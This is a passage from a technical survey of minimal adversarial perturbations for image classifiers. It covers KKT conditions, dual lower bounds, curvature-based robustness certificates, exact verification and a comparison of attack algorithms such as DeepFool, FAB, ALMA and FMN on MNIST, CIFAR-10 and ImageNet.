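For small negative θ, the nearest boundary point is just below x = 1. As θ rises towards zero, the slope of f there approaches zero, so μ and the speed of the boundary grow without limit. Once θ is positive, that point no longer exists, and the nearest boundary point is just beyond x = 3. Xu and colleagues describe this kind of failure, in which the closest point disappears and the speed typically goes to infinity.

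The reverse change is more dangerous because it can't be predicted from the gradient. At θ = 0.01, R is about 3.0025 and μ is about ¼, so the formula predicts that lowering θ to zero will reduce R to 3. R actually drops to 1, because the gap reaches zero at a point far from the old x*.

A training method can avoid depending on x* by increasing a guaranteed lower bound on R. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) derives such a bound from limits on how fast the network's outputs can change. The bound is differentiable, so training can increase it directly, and it remains valid when the nearest point jumps or disappears.

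## When do the conditions prove that no smaller perturbation exists?

Every KKT point of the minimum-norm problem is a perturbation that changes the classifier's output, so its size is an upper bound on R. To prove that no smaller perturbation exists, we also need an equal lower bound on R. We can get this bound from a multiplier, which lets us compare the point with every other input, but not from the second-order test, which compares the point only with its neighbours.

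### A lower bound from a multiplier

Choose any number η ≥ 0 and let d(η) be the minimum, over all inputs x, of

½‖x − x₀‖² + ηf(x).

If x has a different class, then f(x) ≤ 0, so the second term cannot raise the sum. This means that d(η) is at most ½‖x − x₀‖² for every such input, including the nearest one. Therefore d(η) ≤ ½R², and whenever d(η) is not negative,

R ≥ √(2d(η)).

The bound holds for every η ≥ 0, so a poor choice of η weakens the bound but doesn't make it false. In the linear example with a gap of 20 and a gradient of length 5, d(η) = 20η − 12.5η². Choosing η = 0.5 proves that R is at least 3.71. Choosing the KKT multiplier, η = 0.8, gives d = 8 and so R ≥ 4, which is the exact distance.

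The slope of d at η is the value of f at the minimising x, so raising η improves the bound as long as f is positive there. The minimisation over x must be global, which is the difficult part. A search that stops at a merely local minimum overestimates d(η), and the resulting "bound" may exceed R.

Even with a perfect search, the best bound may fall short of ½R². The difference is the duality gap. Take x₀ = 0 and the one-pixel ReLU network

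f(x) = 1 − x − 3 max(0, x − 1).

The boundary is at x = 1, so R = 1. The best multiplier is η = 0.4, which gives d = 0.32 and proves only that R ≥ 0.8. A larger multiplier puts too much weight on f far beyond the boundary, where f is strongly negative. At η = 0.5, for example, the sum falls to 0 at x = 2.

### When bounded curvature closes the gap

Singla and Feizi found a condition under which the inner minimisation is easy and the duality gap is zero. Suppose that the eigenvalues of the second-derivative matrix ∇²f(x) lie between m and M at every input, with m negative and M positive. The function to minimise has the second-derivative matrix I + η∇²f(x). Its eigenvalues are at least 1 + ηm if η is positive and at least 1 + ηM if η is negative, so none of them is negative when

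−1/M ≤ η ≤ −1/m.

Within this range the inner problem is convex, so any stationary point is its global minimum. The range includes negative multipliers because Singla and Feizi write the constraint as f(x) = 0. Negative multipliers don't give a useful bound for a correctly classified input, because the sum at x = x₀ is ηf(x₀), which is negative. Only the upper limit, 1/|m|, matters for the bound.

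Suppose the solution x̂ lies on the decision boundary for some η in this range. Then f(x̂) = 0 and d(η) = ½‖x̂ − x₀‖², so R is at least ‖x̂ − x₀‖. R is also at most ‖x̂ − x₀‖, because x̂ is a boundary point. Therefore R = ‖x̂ − x₀‖, and x̂ is a nearest boundary point.

Setting the gradient of the inner objective to zero gives x̂ − x₀ = −η∇f(x̂), which is the stationarity condition of the minimum-norm problem. So x̂ is a KKT point, and its multiplier is R divided by the length of the gradient. The proof therefore requires

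R / ‖∇f(x*)‖ ≤ 1/|m|.

Conversely, if a KKT point has a multiplier of at most 1/|m|, it is a stationary point of a convex inner problem. It is therefore a global minimum of that problem, so no boundary point is nearer to the original input. The inequality resembles the local second-order test, but m must bound the curvature in every direction at every input, whereas the local test uses only the tangent directions at x*.

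The earlier one-pixel problem with f(u) = 2 + u − u² and x₀ = 0 had two KKT points, u = −1 with multiplier 1/3 and u = 2 with multiplier 2/3. The second derivative of f is −2 everywhere, so the limit on the multiplier is ½. Only u = −1 has a multiplier within this limit, and it is the nearer of the two points to x₀.

On the parabola f(x) = 1 − x₁² − x₂ with x₀ = (0, 0), the eigenvalues are −2 and 0, so the limit is again ½. The inner objective is

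(½ − η)x₁² + ½x₂² − ηx₂ + η.

For η below ½, the minimum is at (0, η), and d(η) = η − ½η², which rises to 0.375 at η = ½. For larger η, the coefficient of x₁² is negative and the minimum is −∞. The duality gap is zero because 0.375 is half of 0.866². The two nearest points have η = ½ and just meet the condition. The KKT point (0, 1), which is not a minimiser, has η = 1 and fails it.

At η = ½ the objective no longer depends on x₁, so every point (x₁, ½) is a solution. Only two of them lie on the boundary, and a search that starts at x₀ would stop at (0, ½), where f is still ½. Singla and Feizi use the distance ‖x̂ − x₀‖ as their certificate, which would be 0.5 here. This lower bound is valid but omits the positive term ηf(x̂). Including that term gives √(2d) ≈ 0.866 from the same computation. Their certificates are therefore smaller than necessary for inputs where the search ends short of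 the boundary.

### Bounding the curvature of a network

To apply the theorem, we need a value of m that provably holds everywhere. For a network with one hidden layer, the second-derivative matrix of f is

Σ a_i σ″(s_i) w_i w_iᵀ,

where w_i holds the input weights of hidden unit i, s_i is the unit's input, σ is the activation function, and a_i is the difference between the unit's output weights for the correct class and the rival. Only σ″(s_i) depends on x, and for the sigmoid function it always lies between −0.096 and 0.096. Singla and Feizi give each unit whichever of these limits makes its term lowest. The smallest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix is a valid m. For deeper networks they combine the norms of the weight matrices into a single number K that bounds the size of every eigenvalue, and set m = −K.

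They then search for η by bisection. For each η, they take up to 20 gradient steps towards the inner minimum, then raise η if f is positive at the result and lower it otherwise. They repeat this 30 times.

The networks had sigmoid activations and 1,024 units per hidden layer, and classified MNIST digits. To keep the curvature low, Singla and Feizi added γK to the training loss. The measured curvature below is the largest eigenvalue they found at test images, averaged over pairs of classes:

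| Layers | Penalty γ | Measured curvature | Proved bound | Provably nearest points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 7.2 | 72 | 2.24% |
| 2 | 0.03 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 44.17% |
| 3 | 0 | 19 | 3,295 | 0.12% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 2.8 | 22.59% |
| 4 | 0 | 87 | 344,000 | 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 2.7 | 19.53% |

The penalty lowered accuracy by at most three percentage points. Without the penalty, the method proved which point was nearest for about one test image in 10,000 on the four-layer network, so the theorem is mainly useful for networks trained to satisfy its condition.

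Shrinking all the logits would also reduce the penalty, but it wouldn't help the proof because the gradient would shrink by the same factor. Training evidently did more than shrink the logits, because the certified distances grew. On four-layer networks, the average rose from 0.005 without the penalty to 1.05 with γ = 0.01. CROWN, a method that encloses the network's output between linear functions, gave averages of 0.20 and 0.41 for these two networks. With two layers, the curvature certificate was larger than CROWN's even without the penalty (0.49 versus 0.28).

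The percentages make the proofs look more complete than they are. Singla and Feizi consider only the class with the second-highest logit at x₀, so the boundary with one of the other eight classes may be closer. Their method also ignores the limits on pixel values, so the nearest point may not be a possible image. The lower bound remains valid without these limits, because adding them can only increase R.

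They solved the fixed-budget problem for many more images. Its inner problem is convex if the multiplier of ½‖x − x₀‖² is at least |m|. When the solution lies on the boundary of the budget ε, this multiplier equals the length of the gradient divided by ε, so the condition is easier to meet when ε is small. At ε = 0.5, they found the provably worst perturbation of every image for all three penalised networks.

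The curvature bound only has to hold in the region the proof covers. Singla and Feizi used this to raise the average certificate of an unpenalised two-layer network from 0.50 to 0.58, but it did not significantly improve certificates for deeper networks. ReLU networks have no second derivative at their kinks, so the theorem does not apply to them.

### Later curvature certificates

If we settle for a lower bound instead of an exact distance, we can skip the search. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derive a formula that works for any ℓp norm. Let g be the dual norm of ∇f(x₀), and let L be a number such that

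‖∇f(x₀ + δ) − ∇f(x₀)‖_* ≤ L‖δ‖ for every δ.

At a distance s from x₀, the gap can fall at a rate of at most g + Ls. Over a distance r it therefore falls by at most gr + ½Lr². It cannot reach zero until this equals f(x₀), which gives

R ≥ (−g + √(g² + 2Lf(x₀))) / L.

Along the direction in which f falls fastest at x₀, the rate is at least g − Ls. If g² ≥ 2Lf(x₀), the class must therefore change by the time the distance reaches

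(g − √(g² − 2Lf(x₀))) / L,

so this is an upper bound on R. Brau and colleagues had to estimate from test images how far they could trust the gradient at x₀. Here a proved value of L settles the question.

For the ellipse f(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 8 with x₀ = (3, 3), the gap is 37, g is 24.7 and L is 8. The formulas give 1.25 ≤ R ≤ 2.53, and the true distance is 2.24. For the parabola, they give a lower bound of 0.618 but no upper bound, because g² = 1 is less than 2Lf(x₀) = 4. The multiplier gave a lower bound of 0.866 with the same curvature constant. In the Euclidean norm, the multiplier's bound is never smaller than the formula's lower bound, because the formula replaces f with a quadratic function that lies on or below it.

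Entesari and colleagues also bound the curvature more tightly. For two functions applied in sequence, first p and then q, they show that

(curvature of the whole) ≤ (curvature of p)(slope of q) + (curvature of q)(slope of p)²

in the Euclidean norm, where each term is the largest value the quantity can take. Applying this layer by layer gives a bound for the whole network. On a six-layer MNIST network, it led to larger certified distances than the bound of Singla and Feizi, with the same search for η.

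They also trained a six-layer fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with a curvature penalty. It classified 56.19% of the test images correctly, and for 47.16% the lower bound proved that no perturbation of Euclidean size 36/255 (about 0.14) changes the answer. The upper bound proved that such a perturbation exists for 6.45% of the images, so the true robust accuracy is at most 49.74%. An ordinary PGD attack lowered this limit to 48.46%, which leaves an uncertainty of 1.3 percentage points. This result is for one perturbation size, and the two bounds may still be far apart for an individual image.

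Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness*, extended their certificate to convolutional networks. They build the main part of the network so that it never increases the Euclidean distance between two inputs, and add a small smooth network with one hidden layer at the end. If no change smaller than r to the small network's input alters the answer, no perturbation of the image smaller than r does either. On CIFAR-10 they certified 67.13% of the test images at a radius of 36/255, while the best earlier network reached 63.31%. Part of the gain may come from a new pooling layer that they also introduced. Even when the certificate is exact for the small network, it is only a lower bound on R, because the main part may shrink distances and may be unable to produce the nearest point that changes the small network's answer.

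### Multipliers for ReLU networks

The kinks of a ReLU network can also go into the constraints. Chiu and Zhang (2023), in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations*, do this for the fixed-budget problem. The output y of a ReLU unit with input s satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ s and y(y − s) = 0,

and no other y does. Chiu and Zhang replace each pixel and each unit's output by a vector of r numbers, and products by inner products. For r = 1 this is the original problem. A larger r allows more solutions, so the lowest gap can only decrease and remains a lower bound on v(ε).

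A standard solver then finds a KKT point of the new problem and its multipliers. Any non-negative multipliers for the inequalities give a valid lower bound on the gap, after a correction based on the smallest eigenvalue of a certain matrix. When the KKT point is a global minimiser, its multipliers prove this, provided that r is large enough and no unit is exactly at its kink. If the eigenvalue is negative, its eigenvector can be used to improve the solution after r is increased by one. In the experiments, r never had to exceed 10.

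For an adversarially trained MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the method certified 762 of 1,000 images at a Euclidean radius of 1. A PGD attack failed on 774, so at most 12 images remained undecided. The best method based on linear programming certified 209, and α,β-CROWN, which splits the problem into cases, certified 672 with a 300-second limit. At a radius of 1.5, the method certified 411 images out of at most 471. It took about a minute or less per image.

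### Exact distances by branching over linear pieces

Within one linear region of a ReLU network, every KKT point is a minimiser, as shown earlier. An exact method therefore must account for every region that could contain a nearer boundary point. Croce and Hein note that checking every region would solve the problem in principle, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the size of the network.

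Mixed-integer programming makes it possible to rule out many regions together. It adds a variable a to each ReLU unit, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. If the unit's input s is known to lie between l < 0 and u > 0, the constraints

y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ ua and y ≤ s − l(1 − a)

force y to equal s when a = 1 and 0 when a = 0. For the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms, everything else in the problem is linear.

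In branch and bound, a solver first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1. This gives a linear program whose minimum is a lower bound on R. The solver then picks a unit, splits the problem into a case where the unit is on and one where it is off, and repeats. It discards a case once the lower bound for that case exceeds the size of the best perturbation found so far, which eliminates every region in the case. When no cases remain, the best perturbation found is provably the smallest. The lower bounds again come from multipliers, since a linear program has no duality gap.

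The worst case still takes exponential time. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the smallest ℓ1 perturbation to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of units. On small networks, the paper's lower bounds were a half to a third of the exact distances, but took less than a ten-thousandth of the time to compute.

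### How large can the network be?

Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested the limits of exact methods in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. Two existing programs, MIPVerify and MarabouOpt, minimise the distance directly. Bosman and colleagues instead used verifiers that check whether any ℓ∞ perturbation up to a given size changes the class, and narrowed down R with a form of binary search over candidate sizes. This method works with any verifier and finds R to within the spacing between candidate sizes, which was 0.002 for MNIST. Each query had a time limit of one hour.

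For 12 fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training, it worked almost every time. Time-outs and memory errors left a wider interval in only 61 of 2,301 cases. The search took an average of 12 queries and almost two hours per training image. Larger networks and adversarial training made the problem much harder. In the table, a case is one test image, and the interval is the range that must contain R:

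| Network | Training | No query answered | Interval widened by failed queries | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 units | Ordinary | 0% | 19% | 0.003 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 units | PGD | 0% | 31% | 0.003 |
| MNIST, convolutional | Ordinary | 0% | 78% | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 units | Ordinary | 30% | 44% | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 units | PGD | 62% | 30% | 0.023 |
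| CIFAR-10, convolutional | PGD | 47% | 51% | 0.046 |

The averages leave out the cases where the verifier didn't answer any queries. In the last row, the average interval is wider than 8/255 (about 0.031), the usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, so the results often can't show whether R is above or below that budget. Adversarial training probably makes verification harder because it increases R, so the verifier has to search a larger set of perturbations, within which more units can switch on or off.

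Near-exact distances could therefore be computed for MNIST networks with a few thousand ReLU units, but not for most images on the CIFAR-10 networks. Bosman and colleagues state that current verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks, which can have billions of weights.

Reusing work between queries can save time. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) computes R for 1,000 MNIST test images to a precision of 0.001. When the verifier proves that a combination of on and off units cannot lead to another class within one budget, it keeps this result for every smaller budget, since shrinking the budget only removes perturbations. The number of possible combinations still grows exponentially with the number of units.

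## How do search algorithms look for KKT points, and how close do they come?

The KKT conditions for the smallest input perturbation depend on the gradient at a boundary point that is not known in advance, so they give no formula for the perturbation when the classifier is a deep network. A search algorithm has to estimate the point and its multiplier together, often from a few hundred or a few thousand gradients. The main families of algorithms differ in how they treat the multiplier. We compare them using the Euclidean norm and a single rival class unless stated otherwise.

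### Penalty methods guess the multiplier

A penalty method replaces the constraint with an extra term in the objective:

minimise ½‖δ‖² + c max(f(x₀ + δ), 0),

where c is a weight chosen in advance. If a local minimiser of this sum lies on the boundary, then δ = −s∇f for some s between 0 and c, which is the KKT condition with η = s. If f is still positive at the minimiser, then δ = −c∇f and the class has not changed. The weight therefore has to be at least as large as the multiplier.

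In the earlier linear example, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 with x₀ = (3, 4), the multiplier is 0.8. A weight of 0.5 gives the perturbation (−1.5, −2), which leaves f at 7.5. Every weight of 0.8 or more gives the nearest boundary point, (0.6, 0.8), because the penalty is zero once the class has changed. Carlini and Wagner use a penalty of this kind but minimise ‖δ‖² instead of half of it, so their weight would have to be at least 1.6.

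Nobody knows the multiplier beforehand, so the method must try several weights and solve a new problem for each. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, point out that the best weight varies by orders of magnitude between inputs and between networks. Part of this variation arises because η depends on the scale of the logits. In their comparison, Carlini and Wagner's attack tries up to nine weights with up to 10,000 steps each.

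Szegedy and colleagues also searched for the weight, but their penalty was the cross-entropy loss for the target class t. Its gradient is

Σ p_j(∇z_j − ∇z_t), summed over all classes j ≠ t,

where p_j is the softmax probability of class j. Every class contributes, including classes that score well below t, whereas the KKT conditions give those classes a multiplier of zero. Suppose the target and the correct class tie with probabilities of 0.4 each, and a third class has 0.2. The third class then has half as much influence on the perturbation as the correct class, although its constraint is inactive. With more than two classes, a minimiser of this sum can therefore lie exactly on the boundary and still not be a KKT point.

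### DeepFool forgets where it started

Linearisation methods need no weight, because the linear problem has an explicit solution. Let g be the gradient of f at the current point x_k, and let P_k(y) be the nearest point to y at which the linear approximation of f at x_k is zero:

P_k(y) = y − [f(x_k) + g·(y − x_k)] g/‖g‖².

DeepFool moves from x_k to P_k(x_k), the point on the approximate boundary closest to x_k, but the rule does not use x₀. At any boundary point with a non-zero gradient, f(x_k) = 0, so the step has length zero and the point is a fixed point of DeepFool, whatever the angle at which the perturbation meets the boundary.

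The ellipse f(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² − 8 = 0 with x₀ = (3, 3) shows the effect. DeepFool's steps approach (2.30, 0.82), which is 2.29 from x₀, while the nearest boundary point, (2, 1), is 2.24 away. At the point DeepFool approaches, the cosine of the angle between −δ and the gradient is 0.956 instead of 1. DeepFool's perturbation is only 2% longer than the smallest one here because the ellipse is a gentle curve in two dimensions.

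Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues proved that DeepFool converges to the boundary if the gradient is never too small and changes slowly enough near the input, but their proof doesn't cover the angle. They also found that DeepFool tends to overshoot the boundary. When they shortened its perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images without changing their direction, the share that still changed the class dropped sharply only at about 90% of the original length. If the perturbations had ended on the boundary, the share would have dropped as soon as they were shortened.

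### Restoring the right angle

SuperDeepFool, the method that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues propose, runs DeepFool until the class changes and then replaces the point x it has reached by

x₀ + [g·(x − x₀)/‖g‖²] g,

where g is now the gradient at x. If x lies on the boundary, this is the point of the tangent plane at x that is nearest to x₀, so the new perturbation is parallel to g. The new point may no longer lie on the boundary, in which case the algorithm runs DeepFool again from there. A point that neither step changes is on the boundary and has a perturbation parallel to the gradient, so it satisfies the KKT conditions.

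They tested versions that perform m DeepFool steps followed by n projections. The cosines below are averages at the end of the perturbation for three CIFAR-10 networks. The last two columns come from a separate comparison on CIFAR-10:

| Method | LeNet | ResNet-18 | WRN-28-10 | Median distance | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 14 |
| m = 1, n = 1 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 22 |
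| m = 1, n = 3 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 26 |
| m = 3, n = 1 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 30 |
| DeepFool until the class changes, n = 1 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 32 |

On ResNet-18, the average cosine rises from cos 82° to cos 44°. Repeating the projection three times does not help. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues suspect that the repetition undoes the progress towards the boundary, since each projection shortens the perturbation.

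A cosine of 0.80 is still far from 1. On a flat boundary, a perturbation with cosine q is 1/q times as long as the shortest one, so a cosine of 0.80 would make it 25% longer. Real boundaries are not flat, and the gradient just beyond the boundary can differ from the gradient on it, so the cosines do not convert directly into excess lengths. The stopping rule probably also contributes to the remaining angle, because the algorithm returns the first projected point that has a different class. Where the boundary curves around the input, the tangent plane lies beyond the boundary, so the first projection usually lands in the other class and the search ends before it can correct the angle further.

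FAB, which searches for minimal perturbations in all three norms, keeps x₀ in every step. Apart from a slight overshoot, its rule is

x_{k+1} = (1 − a)P_k(x_k) + a P_k(x₀),

with a small weight a. For a constant positive a, only KKT points are fixed points: x_{k+1} lies on the approximate boundary, and it can equal x_k only if x_k = P_k(x₀). FAB reduces a as it approaches the boundary, which weakens this pull. It compensates by moving part of the way back towards x₀ whenever the class changes and then continuing the search.

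### Choosing which class to aim for

With many rival classes, a search algorithm also has to choose which boundary to approach. The class with the second-highest logit does not always have the nearest boundary, because a small logit gap does not imply a short distance. MALT, an attack published in 2024, ranks rivals by the linear estimate of their distance, the gap f_j(x₀) divided by the size of its gradient, and runs a targeted search on the classes with the smallest estimates. If one rival has a gap of 2 and a gradient of length 1, and another has a gap of 3 and a gradient of length 3, the estimates are 2 and 1. MALT would target the second rival first, although its logit is lower.

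The ranking needs only one gradient per candidate class, but errors in the linear estimate can make it wrong. For the ellipse, that estimate was 1.50 instead of 2.24. A wrong ranking does not matter as long as the search still tries the nearest class.

### Newton's method on the KKT equations

If we always project x₀ instead of the current point, the rule becomes x_{k+1} = P_k(x₀). This solves the minimum-norm problem exactly for the linear approximation of f, and it also gives an estimate of the multiplier:

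η_{k+1} = [f(x_k) + g·(x₀ − x_k)]/‖g‖².

On the ellipse, the first four estimates are 0.060, 0.157, 0.235 and 0.247, and the true value is 0.25. After three steps the point is (1.98, 1.02), much closer to (2, 1) than the point that DeepFool approaches.

Sequential quadratic programming (SQP) applies Newton's method to the KKT equations and so takes the curvature of f into account as well. With H for the second derivatives of f at x_k, it finds the step d and the next multiplier from

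(I + η_kH)d + η_{k+1}g = x₀ − x_k and g·d = −f(x_k).

At a fixed point, d is zero, so the KKT conditions f(x_k) = 0 and x_k − x₀ = −η_{k+1}g hold. Leaving out H gives the rule x_{k+1} = P_k(x₀) again. Starting from DeepFool's limit on the ellipse, the step without H leads to (1.75, 1.21), and the Newton step with η_k = 0.27 leads to (2.03, 1.01).

We can also work out when the simpler rule converges. Suppose x_k differs from a KKT point by a small distance s along a principal direction of the boundary with curvature k towards the input. If the search takes only a fraction α of each step, the next error in that direction is

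[1 − α(1 − Rk)]s.

At a KKT point that fails the second-order test, Rk exceeds 1 in some direction, so the error grows and the search moves away, which is useful because such points are not minimisers. At a strict local minimiser, 1 − Rk is positive, and the error shrinks if α is less than 2/(1 − Rk). Full steps (α = 1) therefore fail where the boundary bends so sharply away from the input that Rk is below −1. On the ellipse, Rk = −0.8, so full steps land on alternate sides of (2, 1) and each removes only a fifth of the error.

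Beuzeville and colleagues combine both rules in an attack called SQUAT. It starts from a random image of the target class, takes 2,000 steps without second derivatives, and then refines the result with about 20 steps that use them. The best α depended on the network. On an MNIST network trained with TRADES, raising α from 0.4 to 0.5 increased the median distance in a short run from 1.68 to 2.01, whereas a normally trained network did best with 0.9. The convergence condition would explain this difference if the TRADES network's boundary bends away more sharply near some inputs, but Beuzeville and colleagues did not measure the boundary's curvature.

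The refinement requires computing H, which for an MNIST image takes about as much computation as 784 forward and 784 backward passes through the network. If the network has only ReLU units and the constraints use its logits, H is zero away from the kinks, so the two kinds of step differ only in size. The printed algorithm sets the next multiplier to 0.15 times the value that the quadratic problem returns. This makes the curvature term too small for a true Newton step, but the fixed points are still KKT points because the quadratic problem supplies its own multiplier.

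### ALMA updates an estimate of the multiplier

The augmented Lagrangian method keeps the penalty but corrects its weight during the search. Rony and colleagues use this idea in their attack, ALMA. For a penalty function P, a multiplier estimate λ and a parameter ρ that controls how steeply the penalty rises, the method minimises

½‖δ‖² + P(f(x₀ + δ), ρ, λ).

The slope of P with respect to f is λ when f is zero, higher when f is positive and lower when f is negative. At a minimiser of the sum, δ = −P′∇f, where P′ is the slope at the current gap. P′ is therefore the number that satisfies the stationarity condition, so the method uses it as the next estimate:

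λ ← P′(f(x₀ + δ), ρ, λ).

The estimate rises while the input keeps its class and falls once the class has changed. It stays constant only if f = 0, so a fixed point of both the minimisation and the update satisfies the KKT conditions with η = λ.

The textbook version solves the minimisation almost completely before each update of λ. Rony and colleagues found this too slow, so ALMA updates λ after every gradient step. The estimate of λ then jumped to very high values, so they smoothed it by averaging each new value with the previous one, which had a weight of 0.9 in runs of 1,000 steps. For one MNIST image, smoothing reduced the length of the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71. ALMA also raises ρ by 20% whenever ten steps make too little progress and no step so far has changed the class.

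ALMA replaces f with the gap divided by the difference between the highest and third-highest logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes neither this quotient nor its multiplier, so ALMA's multipliers are easier to compare between networks than η. At the boundary, the quotient's multiplier is η times the difference in the denominator, so it also depends on how close the third class is.

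### FMN adjusts the budget

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, avoid the multiplier by working with the fixed-budget problem. Their attack, FMN, alternates between the perturbation and the budget ε. It moves δ a short distance against the gradient of f and projects the result back to a size of at most ε and to the allowed pixel range. Until the class first changes, it sets the budget to

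ε = ‖δ‖ + f(x₀ + δ)/‖∇f(x₀ + δ)‖_*,

which is the size at which a linear gap would reach zero. One over the dual norm of the gradient is the formula for μ, here applied at the current point instead of at x*. Afterwards, FMN multiplies ε by 1 − γ when the class is wrong and by 1 + γ when it is right, with γ shrinking over the run.

For a fixed budget, the projected step leaves δ unchanged only if no small allowed change lowers f to first order. When the budget is the active constraint, this is the stationarity condition of the fixed-budget problem. If f is also zero, δ is a KKT point of the minimum-norm problem. Pintor and colleagues describe the same condition as the gradients of the loss and the norm opposing each other at a local optimum.

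FMN never stays at such a point, however, because the budget always rises or falls. The oscillation dies out because γ and the step size shrink on a fixed schedule, which would be the same if δ were far from stationary. ALMA also reduces its step size, to a hundredth of the initial value. So a distance that has stopped changing is no evidence that either search has reached a KKT point.

### How well do the computed points pass the tests?

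Xu and colleagues directly checked FAB's points against the KKT conditions. For the Euclidean norm, they required the gap to be within 0.1 of zero and the cosine between −δ and the gradient to exceed 0.8. More than 90% of the correctly classified inputs met both criteria.

The cosine cut-off of 0.8 is generous. If θ is the angle between −δ and the gradient, even the best multiplier η leaves an error of length ‖δ‖ sin θ in the stationarity equation δ + η∇f = 0. A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37°, so a point can meet the cut-off with an error as large as 60% of the perturbation's length. The result therefore shows that FAB usually finds roughly the right direction, but not that 90% of its points are close to KKT points.

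The ℓ∞ condition is harder to satisfy because it applies to every pixel. After 20 iterations, FAB's points barely met the requirement that pixels below the maximum change have almost no gradient. Xu and colleagues could not run more iterations during training, so they dropped that requirement. For their smooth version of the boundary, 95% of the points passed the remaining two checks, and they discarded the rest. Their training method therefore uses points that have the right signs on the pixels with the largest changes but are mostly not KKT points.

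### Stopping too early

Most attacks stop after a preset number of iterations. Liang and colleagues tested whether AutoAttack's default of 100 iterations per run is enough for two of its components, FAB and APGD. APGD is a version of PGD that sets its step sizes automatically. They allowed 500 iterations for 88 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 for 85 images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and recorded when each search found its best result. They found that 100 iterations were usually too few. The number needed varied from image to image, and even the higher limits may have been too low.

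PWCF, the solver that Liang and colleagues propose, has a better stopping criterion. It is a form of SQP that estimates second derivatives from successive gradients. It reports the total constraint violation and an estimate of how far the point is from being stationary, and it stops when both are below 0.01. If it reaches its iteration limit first, the user can see from these values that the result is unfinished and decide whether to continue. In the examples they plot, the distance improved only marginally after both values had fallen below 0.01.

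PWCF's estimate of stationarity draws on gradient sampling, which combines gradients from several nearby points. This matters at the kinks of ReLU networks, where the gradient from one side can make a correct solution look wrong, as in the earlier wedge example. Like Clarke's condition, however, this test also accepts some points that are not minimisers.

### What does a stationarity check add?

A stationarity check shows whether the same search could still improve the upper bound on R given by a perturbation's size. The bound's validity does not depend on the check. If the stationarity error is large, a small move along the boundary would probably shorten the perturbation, so more iterations are worthwhile. Once the error is small, more iterations would achieve little, and finding a shorter perturbation, if one exists, requires a different starting point or target class.

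Two networks might both have a median distance of 0.5, one because its boundary is really that far away and the other because the search ran out of iterations. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the distances alone, but they could if the evaluation also reported the share of unfinished searches.

The check is local, so it cannot show that the perturbation is the smallest. Liang and colleagues computed distances in two unusual norms, ℓ1.5 and ℓ8, for 60 CIFAR-10 images, using ten random starts for each image. They then solved the fixed-budget problem with 80% of each distance as the budget. If the distances had been correct, no perturbation within that budget could have changed the class, but the solver found one that did for 1.7% of the images in ℓ1.5 and 6.7% in ℓ8. For these images, the first search had overestimated R by at least 25%.

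On CIFAR-10, PWCF and FAB often ended at clearly different distances from the same image, which means at least one of them had not found the nearest point. Their mean Euclidean distances were almost equal, at 1.00 for PWCF and 1.02 for FAB, but the difference for a single image had a standard deviation of 0.25, more than ten times the mean difference. In the ℓ1 norm the means also differed, at 12.0 for PWCF and 13.9 for FAB.

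Poor numerical scaling can also make a carefully designed solver fail. With a fixed ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 and the cross-entropy loss, PWCF reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 90.8% to 88.7%, while APGD reduced it to 69.4%. When PWCF used the logit gap instead, the accuracy fell to 68.2%. Liang and colleagues attribute the failure to the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which grows so large that it outweighs the constraints.

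### How much do single methods overestimate the distance?

We can't measure the error against R itself for large networks, but we can compare each method with the best result that any method found. The table gives median Euclidean distances from Beuzeville and colleagues for MNIST and from Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues for ImageNet. DDN is the predecessor of FMN and always rescales the perturbation to the full budget:

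| Method | MNIST, ordinary training | MNIST, TRADES | ImageNet, ordinary training | ImageNet, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 1.28 | 2.41 | 0.21 | 1.17 |
| DeepFool | – | – | 0.31 | 1.36 |
| SuperDeepFool | – | – | 0.09 | 0.80 |
| FAB | 1.29 | 1.63 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| SQUAT | 1.22 | 1.55 | – | – |
| ALMA | 1.24 | 1.44 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| DDN | 1.31 | 1.80 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
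| FMN | – | – | 0.10 | 0.82 |

On the MNIST network with ordinary training, all the medians are within 8% of the lowest. On the TRADES network, the median for Carlini and Wagner's attack is 67% above ALMA's. On the ordinary ImageNet network, DeepFool's median is more than three times SuperDeepFool's. The attacks overestimate R by at least this much, since even the lowest median comes from upper bounds.

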